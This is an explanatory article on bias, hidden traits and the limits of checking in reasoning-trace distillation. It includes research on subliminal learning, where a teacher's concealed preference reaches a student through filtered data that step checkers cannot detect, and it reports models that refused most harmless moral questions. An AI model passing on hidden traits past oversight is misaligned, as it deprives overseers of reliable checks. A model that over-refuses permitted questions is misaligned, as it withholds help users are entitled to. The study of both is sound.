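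When the teacher chooses between options, combining samples can make the bias worse. Developers often take a majority vote over several attempts, to pick an answer for training or to judge how confident the teacher is. Consider questions about two people that give no clue to which of them committed a theft. If the teacher picks the stereotyped person 60% of the time, the probability that this option wins a vote over 15 samples is

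$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{15-k}\approx 0.79$$

| Samples per question | Questions labelled with the stereotyped option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 101 | 98% |

Voting selects the most common answer, which may be wrong. The table assumes that the teacher picks the stereotyped option 60% of the time on every question. If the teacher instead picks it 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the rest, voting leaves the overall share at about 60%. But nearly all the questions in the first half get the stereotyped label, and the student's training data no longer shows that the teacher sometimes answered differently.

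### The theory of learning from a biased teacher

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their basic setting, a student fits a function to a teacher's predictions at m inputs by least squares. Let f̂ be the function that the student learns, and f† the best one it could have learned from the true values. Then

$$\|\hat f-f^\dagger\|_m^2 \;\le\; 2\,\langle \hat f-f^\dagger,\,v\rangle_m + B^2$$

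The left side is the student's mean squared distance from f† over the m inputs. On the right, v is the random part of the teacher's predictions, which averages to zero. The angle brackets denote the average product of the two quantities inside them, and B² is the mean squared gap between the teacher's average prediction and the truth. More data can shrink the noise term but not B².

This inequality only limits how large the student's error can be. Yamamoto and Wainwright proved a stronger result for problems they constructed. In these problems, both models use kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, and the teacher smooths its predictions too heavily by a fixed amount. The error of a student trained to match this teacher stays above a constant, no matter how large the sample is or how well the developer tunes the student.

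One proposed remedy is to have the teacher predict the student's current error instead of the answer, using data with known true values. Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher always underestimates by a fifth. A student that copies the teacher's answer gets 8 and stays there. If the teacher predicts errors instead, a student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6 and then to 9.92, getting closer to the true value each time.

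The method works because every round of the calculation uses the true values. Reinforcement learning with known answers gives a reasoning model a similar correction, but many judgements about people have no agreed answer. The theorem covers regression, and the experiments use simulated data and images, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

### Bias in synthetic biographies and survey answers

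In the main experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of real data and synthetic text that the same model had generated.

The researchers studied gender bias using 100-word biographies of people in six professions, and cultural bias using answers to multiple-choice survey questions on topics such as politics and religion. None of the training data were reasoning traces, so the results bear on them only indirectly.

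The researchers used six kinds of prompt to bring out different biases. Three describe one person, and three ask the model to compare two:

| | One trait stated | Several traits stated | Only names given |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A female professor | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture | A person named João |
| Two people | A man and a woman work at the same university; write about "the outstanding one" | The same, with ages and cultures added | The same, with two names |

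They also used a neutral prompt that mentioned only the profession. The training sets had 3,600 examples for gender and 2,833 for culture, and synthetic text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of each set. They then tested the models on ten tasks.

Training on synthetic data made the model more accurate at identifying men's professions from their biographies and less accurate at identifying women's. The model had started out roughly five points more accurate for women, so the change narrowed the gap. The harm was clearer in the salary task, where the model recommended higher salaries for both sexes after training, but with a larger increase for men. In hiring, it chose candidates with Spanish names more often and those with Arabic names less often.

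The effects of the cultural data depended on the task. With 10% or 20% synthetic data, the model generally got better at detecting hate speech, spam and vulgar language. It got worse at tasks more directly about prejudice, such as detecting misogyny, and declined further as the synthetic share grew. With 20% and 50% synthetic data, its stories about characters with Arabic names contained more negative adjectives.

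Li and colleagues then repeated the training for five rounds, mixing real biographies with an equal number written from neutral prompts. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. Yet with neutral prompts, Llama had written more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, so the student did not simply copy the proportions in its data. The synthetic text may have strengthened associations that the model already had.

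Results from other models support this reading. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, shifted in men's favour on salaries and hiring, as Llama had on salaries. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shifted in women's favour. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training in fairness made it more sensitive to gender bias. A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the shift from the prompts alone. The main comparison was between synthetic and real text and included no balanced synthetic set, so some of the effects may come from machine-written text in general.

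The researchers tried three remedies. They put a warning about possible bias before each synthetic text, replaced words that identify a group with a placeholder, or added a term to the training loss that pulled together the model's internal representations of synthetic and real text. The warning worked best for simple gender tasks. The placeholders helped most when only 5% of the data was synthetic, and the extra loss term did better on classification and salaries than on hiring. No remedy worked on all the tasks.

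### Stereotypes in distilled reasoning models

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size and family, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To measure stereotyping, they sampled five responses to each of about 3,460 prompts and had a model judge mark the stereotyped ones. A separate automatic detector scored toxicity. Both measures covered only the final response, not the trace.

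| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Fine-tuned on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% | 4.46% |
| Stereotyped responses, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.82% | 8.75% | 6.85% |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% | 41.93% |
| Toxicity, instructions that forbid it | 13.46% | 13.77% | 40.89% |

With neutral instructions, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses about twice as often as the ordinary ones but were only slightly more toxic. The students may have picked up stereotypes from the teacher, but the comparison doesn't include the teacher's own rate. They may instead have lost some of the restraint that instruction tuning normally provides.

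The last column makes inheritance harder to establish. DeepSeek also made its distilled models by fine-tuning them on traces, so the last two columns describe similar training. Yet the distilled models became more prone to stereotypes, while the models in the last column mainly became more toxic. The models in the last column also refused to answer 83% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. Their low rate of stereotyping under neutral instructions may partly reflect a failure to answer properly.

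Kini and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning shifts a model's behaviour broadly, and that long traces let many small changes add up. The distilled models were also less likely to leak private data when earlier examples in the prompt encouraged it, doing so in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. A broad shift could explain both this improvement and the rise in stereotyping.

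### When reasoning traces reduce bias

Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) found in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* that fine-tuning on reasoning traces made models less biased. A separate teacher, a DeepSeek distilled model with 32 billion parameters, wrote traces for ordinary reading questions unrelated to fairness. The researchers kept the traces with correct answers and fine-tuned three smaller models on them.

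They tested the students on BBQ, a standard test of social bias. Some of its questions give too little information to answer. A passage might mention a young and an old job applicant, for example, and then ask which one is bad with computers. The correct response is that the passage does not say. Other questions supply the missing fact, so the model has to use it even if it contradicts a stereotype. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent:

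| Questions | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, too little information | 15.8 | 71.3 | 75.8 |
| Age, enough information | 77.8 | 63.8 | 93.3 |
| Religion, too little information | 12.5 | 69.0 | 90.2 |
| Religion, enough information | 66.5 | 62.6 | 90.5 |
| Nationality, too little information | 15.3 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
| Nationality, enough information | 68.8 | 67.6 | 96.6 |

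On questions with too little information, training on answers alone produced 73% to 92% of the improvement. The reading data included unanswerable questions, so even without traces the student could learn to say that a passage lacks the answer. When the passage did contain the answer, training on answers alone lowered accuracy, perhaps because the student declined to answer too often, while training on traces raised it considerably.

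When Kabra and colleagues trained the same student model only on traces with wrong answers, its accuracy on the age questions fell to about 16%, whether or not the passage contained the answer. Wrong-answer traces had done far less damage in mathematics. Since the student failed equally on both kinds of question, it probably lost the ability to answer from a passage rather than learned a prejudice about age.

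Deleting traces with prejudiced steps may not remove all the bias, because biased answers don't always come with biased reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) prompted five models to reason through BBQ questions, without training them on traces. A larger Llama model judged whether the reasoning was biased. The correlation between its judgments and bias in the answers was always below 0.6, and ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and social class. Even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation. However, the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, so ordinary mistakes may have weakened the correlation.

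When Rajwal and colleagues inserted a model's own biased reasoning into its prompt, its answers became less accurate. Unbiased reasoning generally made them more accurate, but it helped less when it came from a different model. A filter for prejudiced steps could therefore remove some of the bias, but it would miss biased answers that follow neutral-looking reasoning.

Studies of reasoning and bias also disagree because they measure different things. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on pairs of personal profiles that differed only in sex or race. The models predicted high income, repeat offending or credit default, once with a reasoning trace and once without. In 3,508 of 41,404 pairs, the two profiles received the same prediction without a trace but different predictions with one. The reverse happened in only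 620 pairs.

The imbalance was greatest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Reasoning created 1,308 differences and removed 91. The experiment did not include DeepSeek-R1 itself, so it can't show where this sensitivity came from.

Changed predictions amount to a consistent bias only if they favour one group more than another. If half of the changes favour men and half favour women, the model is treating individuals inconsistently, but neither group does worse overall. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning widened the gap between groups in four of nine combinations of model and dataset, narrowed it in four, and left it almost unchanged in one. The gap never changed by more than 3.5 percentage points, so many of the individual differences seem to have cancelled out. They can still be unfair to the person whose prediction depended on sex or race.

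### Traits that leave no visible sign

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student trained on the remaining responses, without the instructions about cats, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

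*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces. So in distillation, a trace could pass on a trait even if its answer and every step were correct, and neither the final-answer filter nor a check of each step would catch the trait.

In the original experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model or had closely matched behaviour. A likely reason is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to generate. A student with the same starting parameters can learn to generate similar numbers through a similar internal change, which also affects what it writes about animals. In a different model, the same numbers may have no connection to cats.

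Many ordinary cases of distillation don't meet this condition, such as training a Qwen student on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The condition does hold when a company uses one version of a model to train another, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's traces. It may also have exceptions, since Vo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language text carried a trait between different architectures. Reasoning traces are mostly natural language, so experiments with numbers may understate the risk.

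The main dispute in 2026 is whether subliminal learning depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α controls the size of the change. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

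Nief and colleagues used the same Qwen model as teacher and student and varied the LoRA rank. With a teacher model that had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The rank with the strongest effect ranged from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

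Like Vo and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found the effect in open models only with low-rank training. But they see the restriction to a small change as part of how subliminal learning works rather than a reason to dismiss it, so the two groups disagree mainly about terminology. It is unclear whether the effect also depends on low-rank training in closed models. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transmission in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

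The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained the rank-32 wolf student with Qwen's default system prompt. When they tested it without that prompt, its share of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Vo and colleagues studied how long a trait lasts when each student teaches the next. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, collected number sequences from it, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them with LoRA. They repeated this for ten generations in three chains. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test response. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth, a relative loss of about 10% per generation after the first. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 responses. The researchers picked two of the three teachers because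 most of their output passed the numbers-only filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the untrained model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. The researchers then added one student's average internal shift to the untrained model. That model began to mention owls without the system prompt, although the student itself did not.

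## Why reasoning traces are hard to check in bulk

The final-answer filter takes little compute because it only compares one short answer with another. To find a flawed step, a person or a program has to follow the argument. DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so a checker for data on this scale has to be efficient as well as accurate.

### Dividing a trace into steps

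Most checkers mark individual steps, but a trace is continuous text, so software has to divide it first. The usual method starts a new step at every blank line. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that this can cut a program or a derivation in two and works poorly when a model uses few line breaks. A language model could divide the text by meaning, but it might place the boundaries differently each time or alter the wording as it copies. The researchers instead start a new step only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. Under this rule, solutions that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the 2026 AIME averaged 154 steps.

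A trace's step error rate depends on how the trace is divided into steps. One false sentence makes 10% of the steps wrong if the text is split into 10 steps, but only 2% if it is split into 50. The rate also depends on whether steps that rely on an earlier error count as wrong. If step 3 of 10 contains a wrong number that every later step uses, the trace has one wrong step when only the original mistake counts, and eight when the steps built on it count too. Wang and colleagues told their model judges to mark every step that rests on an earlier error. Step error rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same rules for dividing traces and counting errors.

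### Human readers

A human checker reads the question and the trace and reports which steps are wrong. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 crowd workers to test how well ordinary readers do this. Each worker read one model-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some explanations were clean, and the researchers had put a single kind of error into the others:

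| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. Readers who agreed with the model's verdict also reported fewer errors. The readers were non-specialists giving quick yes-or-no answers on questions with no agreed solution. A mathematician paid to check a derivation would probably do better.

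Having people check every trace in a large corpus costs too much. The workers earned $12 to $15 an hour, and at $15 an hour and ten minutes per trace, checking a million traces would take about 167,000 hours and cost $2.5 million. People who can judge Olympiad proofs or medical diagnoses would cost more and probably need longer. In practice, people label a few hundred or a few thousand traces, and developers use those labels to test automatic checkers.

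### Process reward models and model judges

A process reward model takes a question and a trace divided into steps, and returns a score for each step. Some developers train it on steps labelled by people. Others produce the labels automatically by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75. The trained model takes little compute to run because it reads a trace once and writes no analysis. But automatic labels share the weakness of the final-answer filter. A model that recovers from a false step or remembers the answer will often reach the right result anyway, so the false step gets a high score.

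A model judge is a general language model prompted to find errors. It lists the errors it finds, usually with the location of each and an explanation. It needs no special training, but it has to reason at length. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 14,500 tokens to check each solution, although the solutions averaged only 2,000.

Those tests used Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 solutions that leading models wrote for recent mathematics competitions. Human annotators labelled the steps. An average solution has 9.3 steps, 3.9 of them wrong. A good checker needs high recall R, the share of wrong steps that it flags, and high specificity S, the share of right steps that it leaves alone. The benchmark's main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

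$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2RS}{R+S}$$

A program that flagged half of all steps as wrong at random would score 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. According to Wang and colleagues, the strongest process reward models in the benchmark's original evaluation scored between 35 and 60. A model can score near 50 without guessing. Nemotron 3 Super, used as a judge, scored 50.6 because it caught only 34.5% of the wrong steps, although it flagged just 5% of the right ones.

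The single judges in the table date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better. The rates for correct steps are calculated from the study's figures for recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity.

| Checker | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 10.1% | 73.7 |
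| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 11.0% | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 9.7% | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three runs | 55.3% | 7.1% | 69.3 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b runs, majority vote | 52.4% | 5.6% | 67.4 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b runs, all flags kept | 74.1% | 12.7% | 80.2 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b runs, deliberation | 78.6% | 13.6% | 82.3 |

### Juries of cheaper models

The last row shows the researchers' own method, a jury of model judges. Several judges read the same solution independently, and each lists the flaws it finds, giving a step number, a quotation and a severity level for each. In the deliberation version, the judges then debate these findings. A moderator model, which is given neither the problem nor the solution, chooses which judge responds next and writes up what they agree on. In a shorter version, called consolidation, one model rereads the solution and all the findings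 and decides which findings to keep.

The jury in the table is three runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The jury came close to GPT-5.4 and clearly outperformed the other commercial models. Most of the gain came from pooling the findings, since keeping every flag scored 80.2. A majority vote did worse than the best single run because the judges rarely cited exactly the same steps. A jury of five different open models scored 80.8, so mixing models was unnecessary.

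Checking the 200 solutions cost $79.13 with Claude Opus 4.6, $12.35 with the deliberating jury and $6.50 with the consolidating jury, which scored 80.3. The juries used several times as many tokens as Opus, but each output token cost about a fortieth as much. Deliberation is slow because the judges have to run one after another. Wang and colleagues also mention legal limits on using closed models to train others, which is another reason to prefer open judges.

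Even the cheapest jury costs about 3 cents per solution. DeepSeek estimated that it spent a little over 1 cent of computing on each training sample, and those samples were more than twice as long as the solutions the jury checked. Checking a trace can therefore cost several times as much as writing it. Checking a million solutions of the length in Hard2Verify would cost about $33,000 with consolidation, $62,000 with deliberation and $396,000 with Claude Opus 4.6.

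Accuracy drops on longer traces. DeltaBench contains 1,236 traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, the kind of models developers use as teachers, and covers mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Its annotators marked whole sections, each several steps long. GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 on DeltaBench, the deliberating jury 61.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 58.4, not far above the 50 that random flagging would score. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for ten of the longest traces, even after several attempts.

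### Why most flags can be false

In Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are wrong. Developers hope that their own data is much cleaner, but a cleaner corpus makes each flag less trustworthy. If a share π of all steps is wrong, the precision of a judge, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)(1-S)}$$

On Hard2Verify, Claude Opus 4.6 flags 62.5% of wrong steps and about 10% of right ones. Out of every 1,000 steps in the benchmark, 420 are wrong. It flags about 262 of those and 58 of the 580 right steps, so 82% of its flags are correct. At the same rates, in a corpus where 5% of steps are wrong, it would flag 31 of the 50 wrong steps in every 1,000 and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false.

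| Checker | Precision if 42% of steps are wrong | Precision if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 25% |
| Three gpt-oss-120b runs, deliberation | 81% | 23% |
| Three gpt-oss-120b runs, majority vote | 87% | 33% |

The majority vote has the lowest balanced F1 of the four but the highest precision, because it flags so few correct steps as errors. A developer with fairly clean data might still prefer it, even though it misses nearly half of the errors.

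DeltaBench shows the problem in real traces. About 11% of its sections count as faulty. If Claude Opus 4.6 caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as on Hard2Verify, this low share of faulty sections alone would lower its precision from 82% to 44%. The model also flagged 31% of DeltaBench's good sections, and its actual precision was 17%. DeltaBench's own scoring method, which averages over traces and ignores flags after the last annotated section, gives a precision of 43%.

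A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer discards every trace that contains a flag. A judge with 90% specificity wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. If those false flags are independent, a 50-step trace with no errors has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of passing. In a million 50-step traces, with 5% of the steps wrong and the errors scattered at random, the judge flags 1.6 million wrong steps and 4.75 million correct ones, and misses 0.9 million errors. Only about 1,200 traces pass, and about 800 of those still contain an error. If all the errors instead fall in a fifth of the traces, the other 800,000 have no errors, but only about 4,100 of them pass.

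In practice, flags cluster in the same solutions. Wang and colleagues ran a jury of four other open models on 1,920 AIME solutions from Nemotron 3 Super, and it flagged only about 3% of the steps. Flags scattered at random would have left about 1% of the solutions unflagged, but 54% had no flags. The jury flagged 97% of the solutions with wrong answers and 33% of those with right answers. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the flagged solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning and how many were false alarms. At the same overall rate, a developer who discarded every flagged trace would still lose about 457,000 out of a million.

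A developer can also rewrite a flagged trace instead of deleting it. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when a second attempt is worthwhile. If R′ is the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs and D the share of right answers that it spoils, retrying improves accuracy when the share of flagged traces with wrong answers exceeds

$$\frac{D}{R'+D}$$

In the AIME experiment, Nemotron 3 Super retried its flagged solutions with the jury's comments in the prompt. It corrected 181 of 372 wrong answers and spoiled 18 of 505 right ones. At these rates, retries fix more answers than they spoil if more than about 7% of the flagged solutions are wrong, so even a judge whose flags are mostly false could be useful. But the experiment included no retries without feedback, so some of the repairs may come from trying again. When the model saw only the locations of the flagged steps,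 it still corrected 146 answers. The experiment also scored only final answers, and a retry could replace a wrong answer with a flawed positive, meaning a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

### Measuring a judge's false alarms

These calculations need a reliable false-alarm rate, which studies of judges don't always measure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on simulated customer-service agents by inserting faults into correct runs. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left that reply unchanged, and the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It flagged the same runs equally often before the faults were inserted, so it hadn't detected the faults.

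When the same 14-billion-parameter model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because the 95% confidence interval still extends to 3.6%. If 5% of all runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would make almost half of the model's flags false. Lowering the interval's upper end to 0.1% would take about 3,700 clean runs with no false alarms.

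### Omissions and wrong plans

A judge that attaches each flag to a step has no obvious place to report a missing step. If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, every sentence in it may be true. Omissions were the hardest errors for Park and colleagues' readers to catch. The vision-language models they tested on the same explanations also missed omissions far more often than contradictions and inventions.

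Wrong plans that a model carries out correctly are also hard to detect. Hegde studied them in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old model that solved only 28% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. The owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but the first multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, which the problem gives no reason to do.

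In 67.1% of the model's failures, a computer algebra system found no false equation. Hegde built a detector that also checked whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether each value had a source, and whether the trace calculated the quantity asked for. It flagged 12% of the traces that correctly executed a wrong plan, but 18.3% of the correct traces. Current models fail on different problems, so the 67.1% is not an estimate for a modern teacher. But for any model, checking the arithmetic can't show whether it fits the question.

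### Running a trace as a program

Software can still check calculations more reliably than a model judge. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts a trace into a small program with four kinds of step: computations, assumptions, deductions and a conclusion. Software then runs the computations, compares the results with the trace, and checks that each step uses only facts from the question or earlier steps. It can also test conditions that must hold throughout, such as a robot never entering a forbidden square.

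The conversion itself relies on language models. If a model is given a faulty trace along with the question, it might leave out the condition that the trace violates. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model first extract the facts and conditions from the question alone, then translate the trace in a separate call. A model judge checks deductions that a computer can't execute, such as inferences from common sense, so the check on those steps is only as reliable as the judge.

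Hegde looked for wrong plans by turning traces into programs. The method replaces the numbers in a trace with variables, changes one quantity in the question, and compares the program's answer with the original model's answer to the changed question. For the egg problem with a price of $5 instead of $2, the program gave 205 but the model answered 450. The mismatch suggests that the model doesn't consistently follow the method described in the trace.

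This test, which takes roughly one extra answer to run, rejected 81.4% of the traces with wrong plans or misread questions. But it also rejected 45.5% of the correct traces, and it worked on only 847 of the 1,319 problems. Of the traces it accepted, 60.6% had correct answers, compared with 31.6% of all traces tested. A stronger model would answer the changed question correctly more often, which should reduce the false rejections.

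### Translating steps into Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. To check a natural-language step, a translator, usually a language model, first writes it as a formal statement. For example, "Let a, b and c be real numbers with a > b and b > c. Then a > c" becomes

$$a,b,c\in\mathbb{R},\quad a>b,\quad b>c\;\;\vdash\;\;a>c$$

with the premises on the left of the ⊢ sign and the conclusion on the right. A second model, the prover, then searches for a proof of the statement and for a proof of its negation. If Lean accepts the first, the statement is true, and if it accepts the second, the statement is false. If the prover finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

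Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement only. If the translator changes the meaning of the original step, Lean may verify a different claim. *FaithformBench* gives examples of false steps that became true statements in this way. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) created the false steps by altering correct ones:

| False step | Formal statement | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator restored the correct number |
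| The segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | The geometry is missing |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45) | The same, but x must be a whole number | No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same, for whole numbers n | Lean rounds whole-number division down, so both sides are 0 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, with itself as a premise | The statement assumes its own conclusion |

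The benchmark contains 12,784 such pairs of correct and altered steps, taken from solutions that human experts had found free of errors. A good translator should turn the correct step into a provable statement and the altered one into a refutable statement. Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained for translation and four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four specialised models often repaired errors silently. Goedel handled correct steps best, but it also repaired errors most often on the three harder sets of problems. The general-purpose models did so much less often, although three of the examples in the table come from them.

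Training is a likely cause, because developers train specialised translators mostly on true statements and correct proofs. A model therefore learns to produce something provable, which helps with proving theorems but makes mistakes harder to find. The benchmark probably also understates the problem, because it can't detect a translation that changes the meaning of a step without changing whether it is true.

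Translating a whole proof gives a model more context to repair it with. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed one number or symbol in each of several hundred proofs and gave them to seven models. Five of the models carried the change into Lean only about 6% of the time, counting only outputs where the researchers could tell whether it had been kept. The other two, built specifically to translate proofs, did so 42% and 26% of the time. One of these two was given "Rewrite 4 as 5²" and wrote 4 = 2², as in the original proof.

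The researchers also deleted the justification for a step but kept its result. On one set of competition problems, the models supplied their own justification in 57% to 86% of the outputs that the researchers could classify. This kind of translation therefore hides omissions, which people and model judges already tend to miss.

Models also fail to translate many sound proofs correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, produced fully correct translations of 26.4% of the unaltered MATH-500 proofs, with one attempt each. Rewording a proof without changing its mathematics could raise or lower a model's success rate by several points. More attempts or newer models would presumably raise the rate, but at 26.4%, a developer who kept only formally verified traces would lose most of the good ones. The loss would probably be greatest among long and difficult proofs, which the final-answer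 filter already makes scarce.

### Lean checks in a university course

Formal checking works better when it is prepared for a narrow subject. *LeanSide* checks university students' linear algebra proofs and explains the results in ordinary language. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied 23 students who wrote 137 proofs with it, and experts reviewed every translation. The system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

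In 12 of these 40 cases, the cause was a small slip that made a step impossible to write in Lean. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for instance, the dimensions no longer matched, and Lean rejected the statement before anyone could try to prove or refute it. The translator kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake even though it had been instructed to preserve such mistakes.

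LeanSide also tests for omissions. After verifying the individual steps, it tries to derive the full result from them and reports the proof as incomplete if it can't. This matters because 24 of the 137 proofs contained only correct steps but did not reach the result. The system rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete proof. It more often rejected correct ones, with 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs reported as either wrong (11) or incomplete (four).

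Two features of this setting would be hard to reproduce for a million traces. Guo and colleagues prepared a library of small theorems based on the expected solutions to each question, and unusual but valid approaches sometimes failed because the library didn't cover them. The students also saw each translation in plain language and recognised 83% of the unfaithful ones, whereas in bulk checking nobody compares the translation with the original.

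### Subjects beyond formal proof

A formal check needs precise definitions of every term in a claim. Mathematics and many computer programs have them. Researchers have also translated parts of tax law and some medical guidelines into formal terms, because written rules determine the answer there. Even in mathematics, some steps contain nothing to prove. Cornish and colleagues excluded 2,298 of 15,082 steps because those steps only introduced a variable or a definition.

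Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether a premise about the world is true. If a translator's premise is the earlier claim that a normal troponin level makes a heart attack unlikely, Lean will verify any diagnosis that follows from it, but the claim itself has to be checked against clinical evidence. The same applies to claims about history, chemistry experiments or what a person in a story intended. Lean can also miss errors in word problems. If a translator formalises the egg trace one equation at a time, Lean will confirm that 16 × 3 = 48, although the story gives no reason to multiply.

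## Why the teacher's confidence does not carry over

A correct trace shows that the teacher solved a problem once, but not how often it would solve that problem. Checking every step can't recover this success rate. Distillation loses some of the information about it when it turns the teacher's probabilities into text, and more when it filters that text. Any information that remains describes the teacher's ability, but the student's confidence should match its own accuracy.

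### What sampling leaves out

A sampled trace records only one of the options the teacher might have chosen, and a few traces per question are a poor guide to the teacher's success rate. If the teacher solves a question 60% of the time, it will still get four out of four attempts right 13% of the time, the same result as for a question it always solves.

Sampling makes this record noisy but does not bias it. On average, fine-tuning on unfiltered samples moves the student towards the teacher's distribution, so with enough samples the student would also solve that question about 60% of the time.

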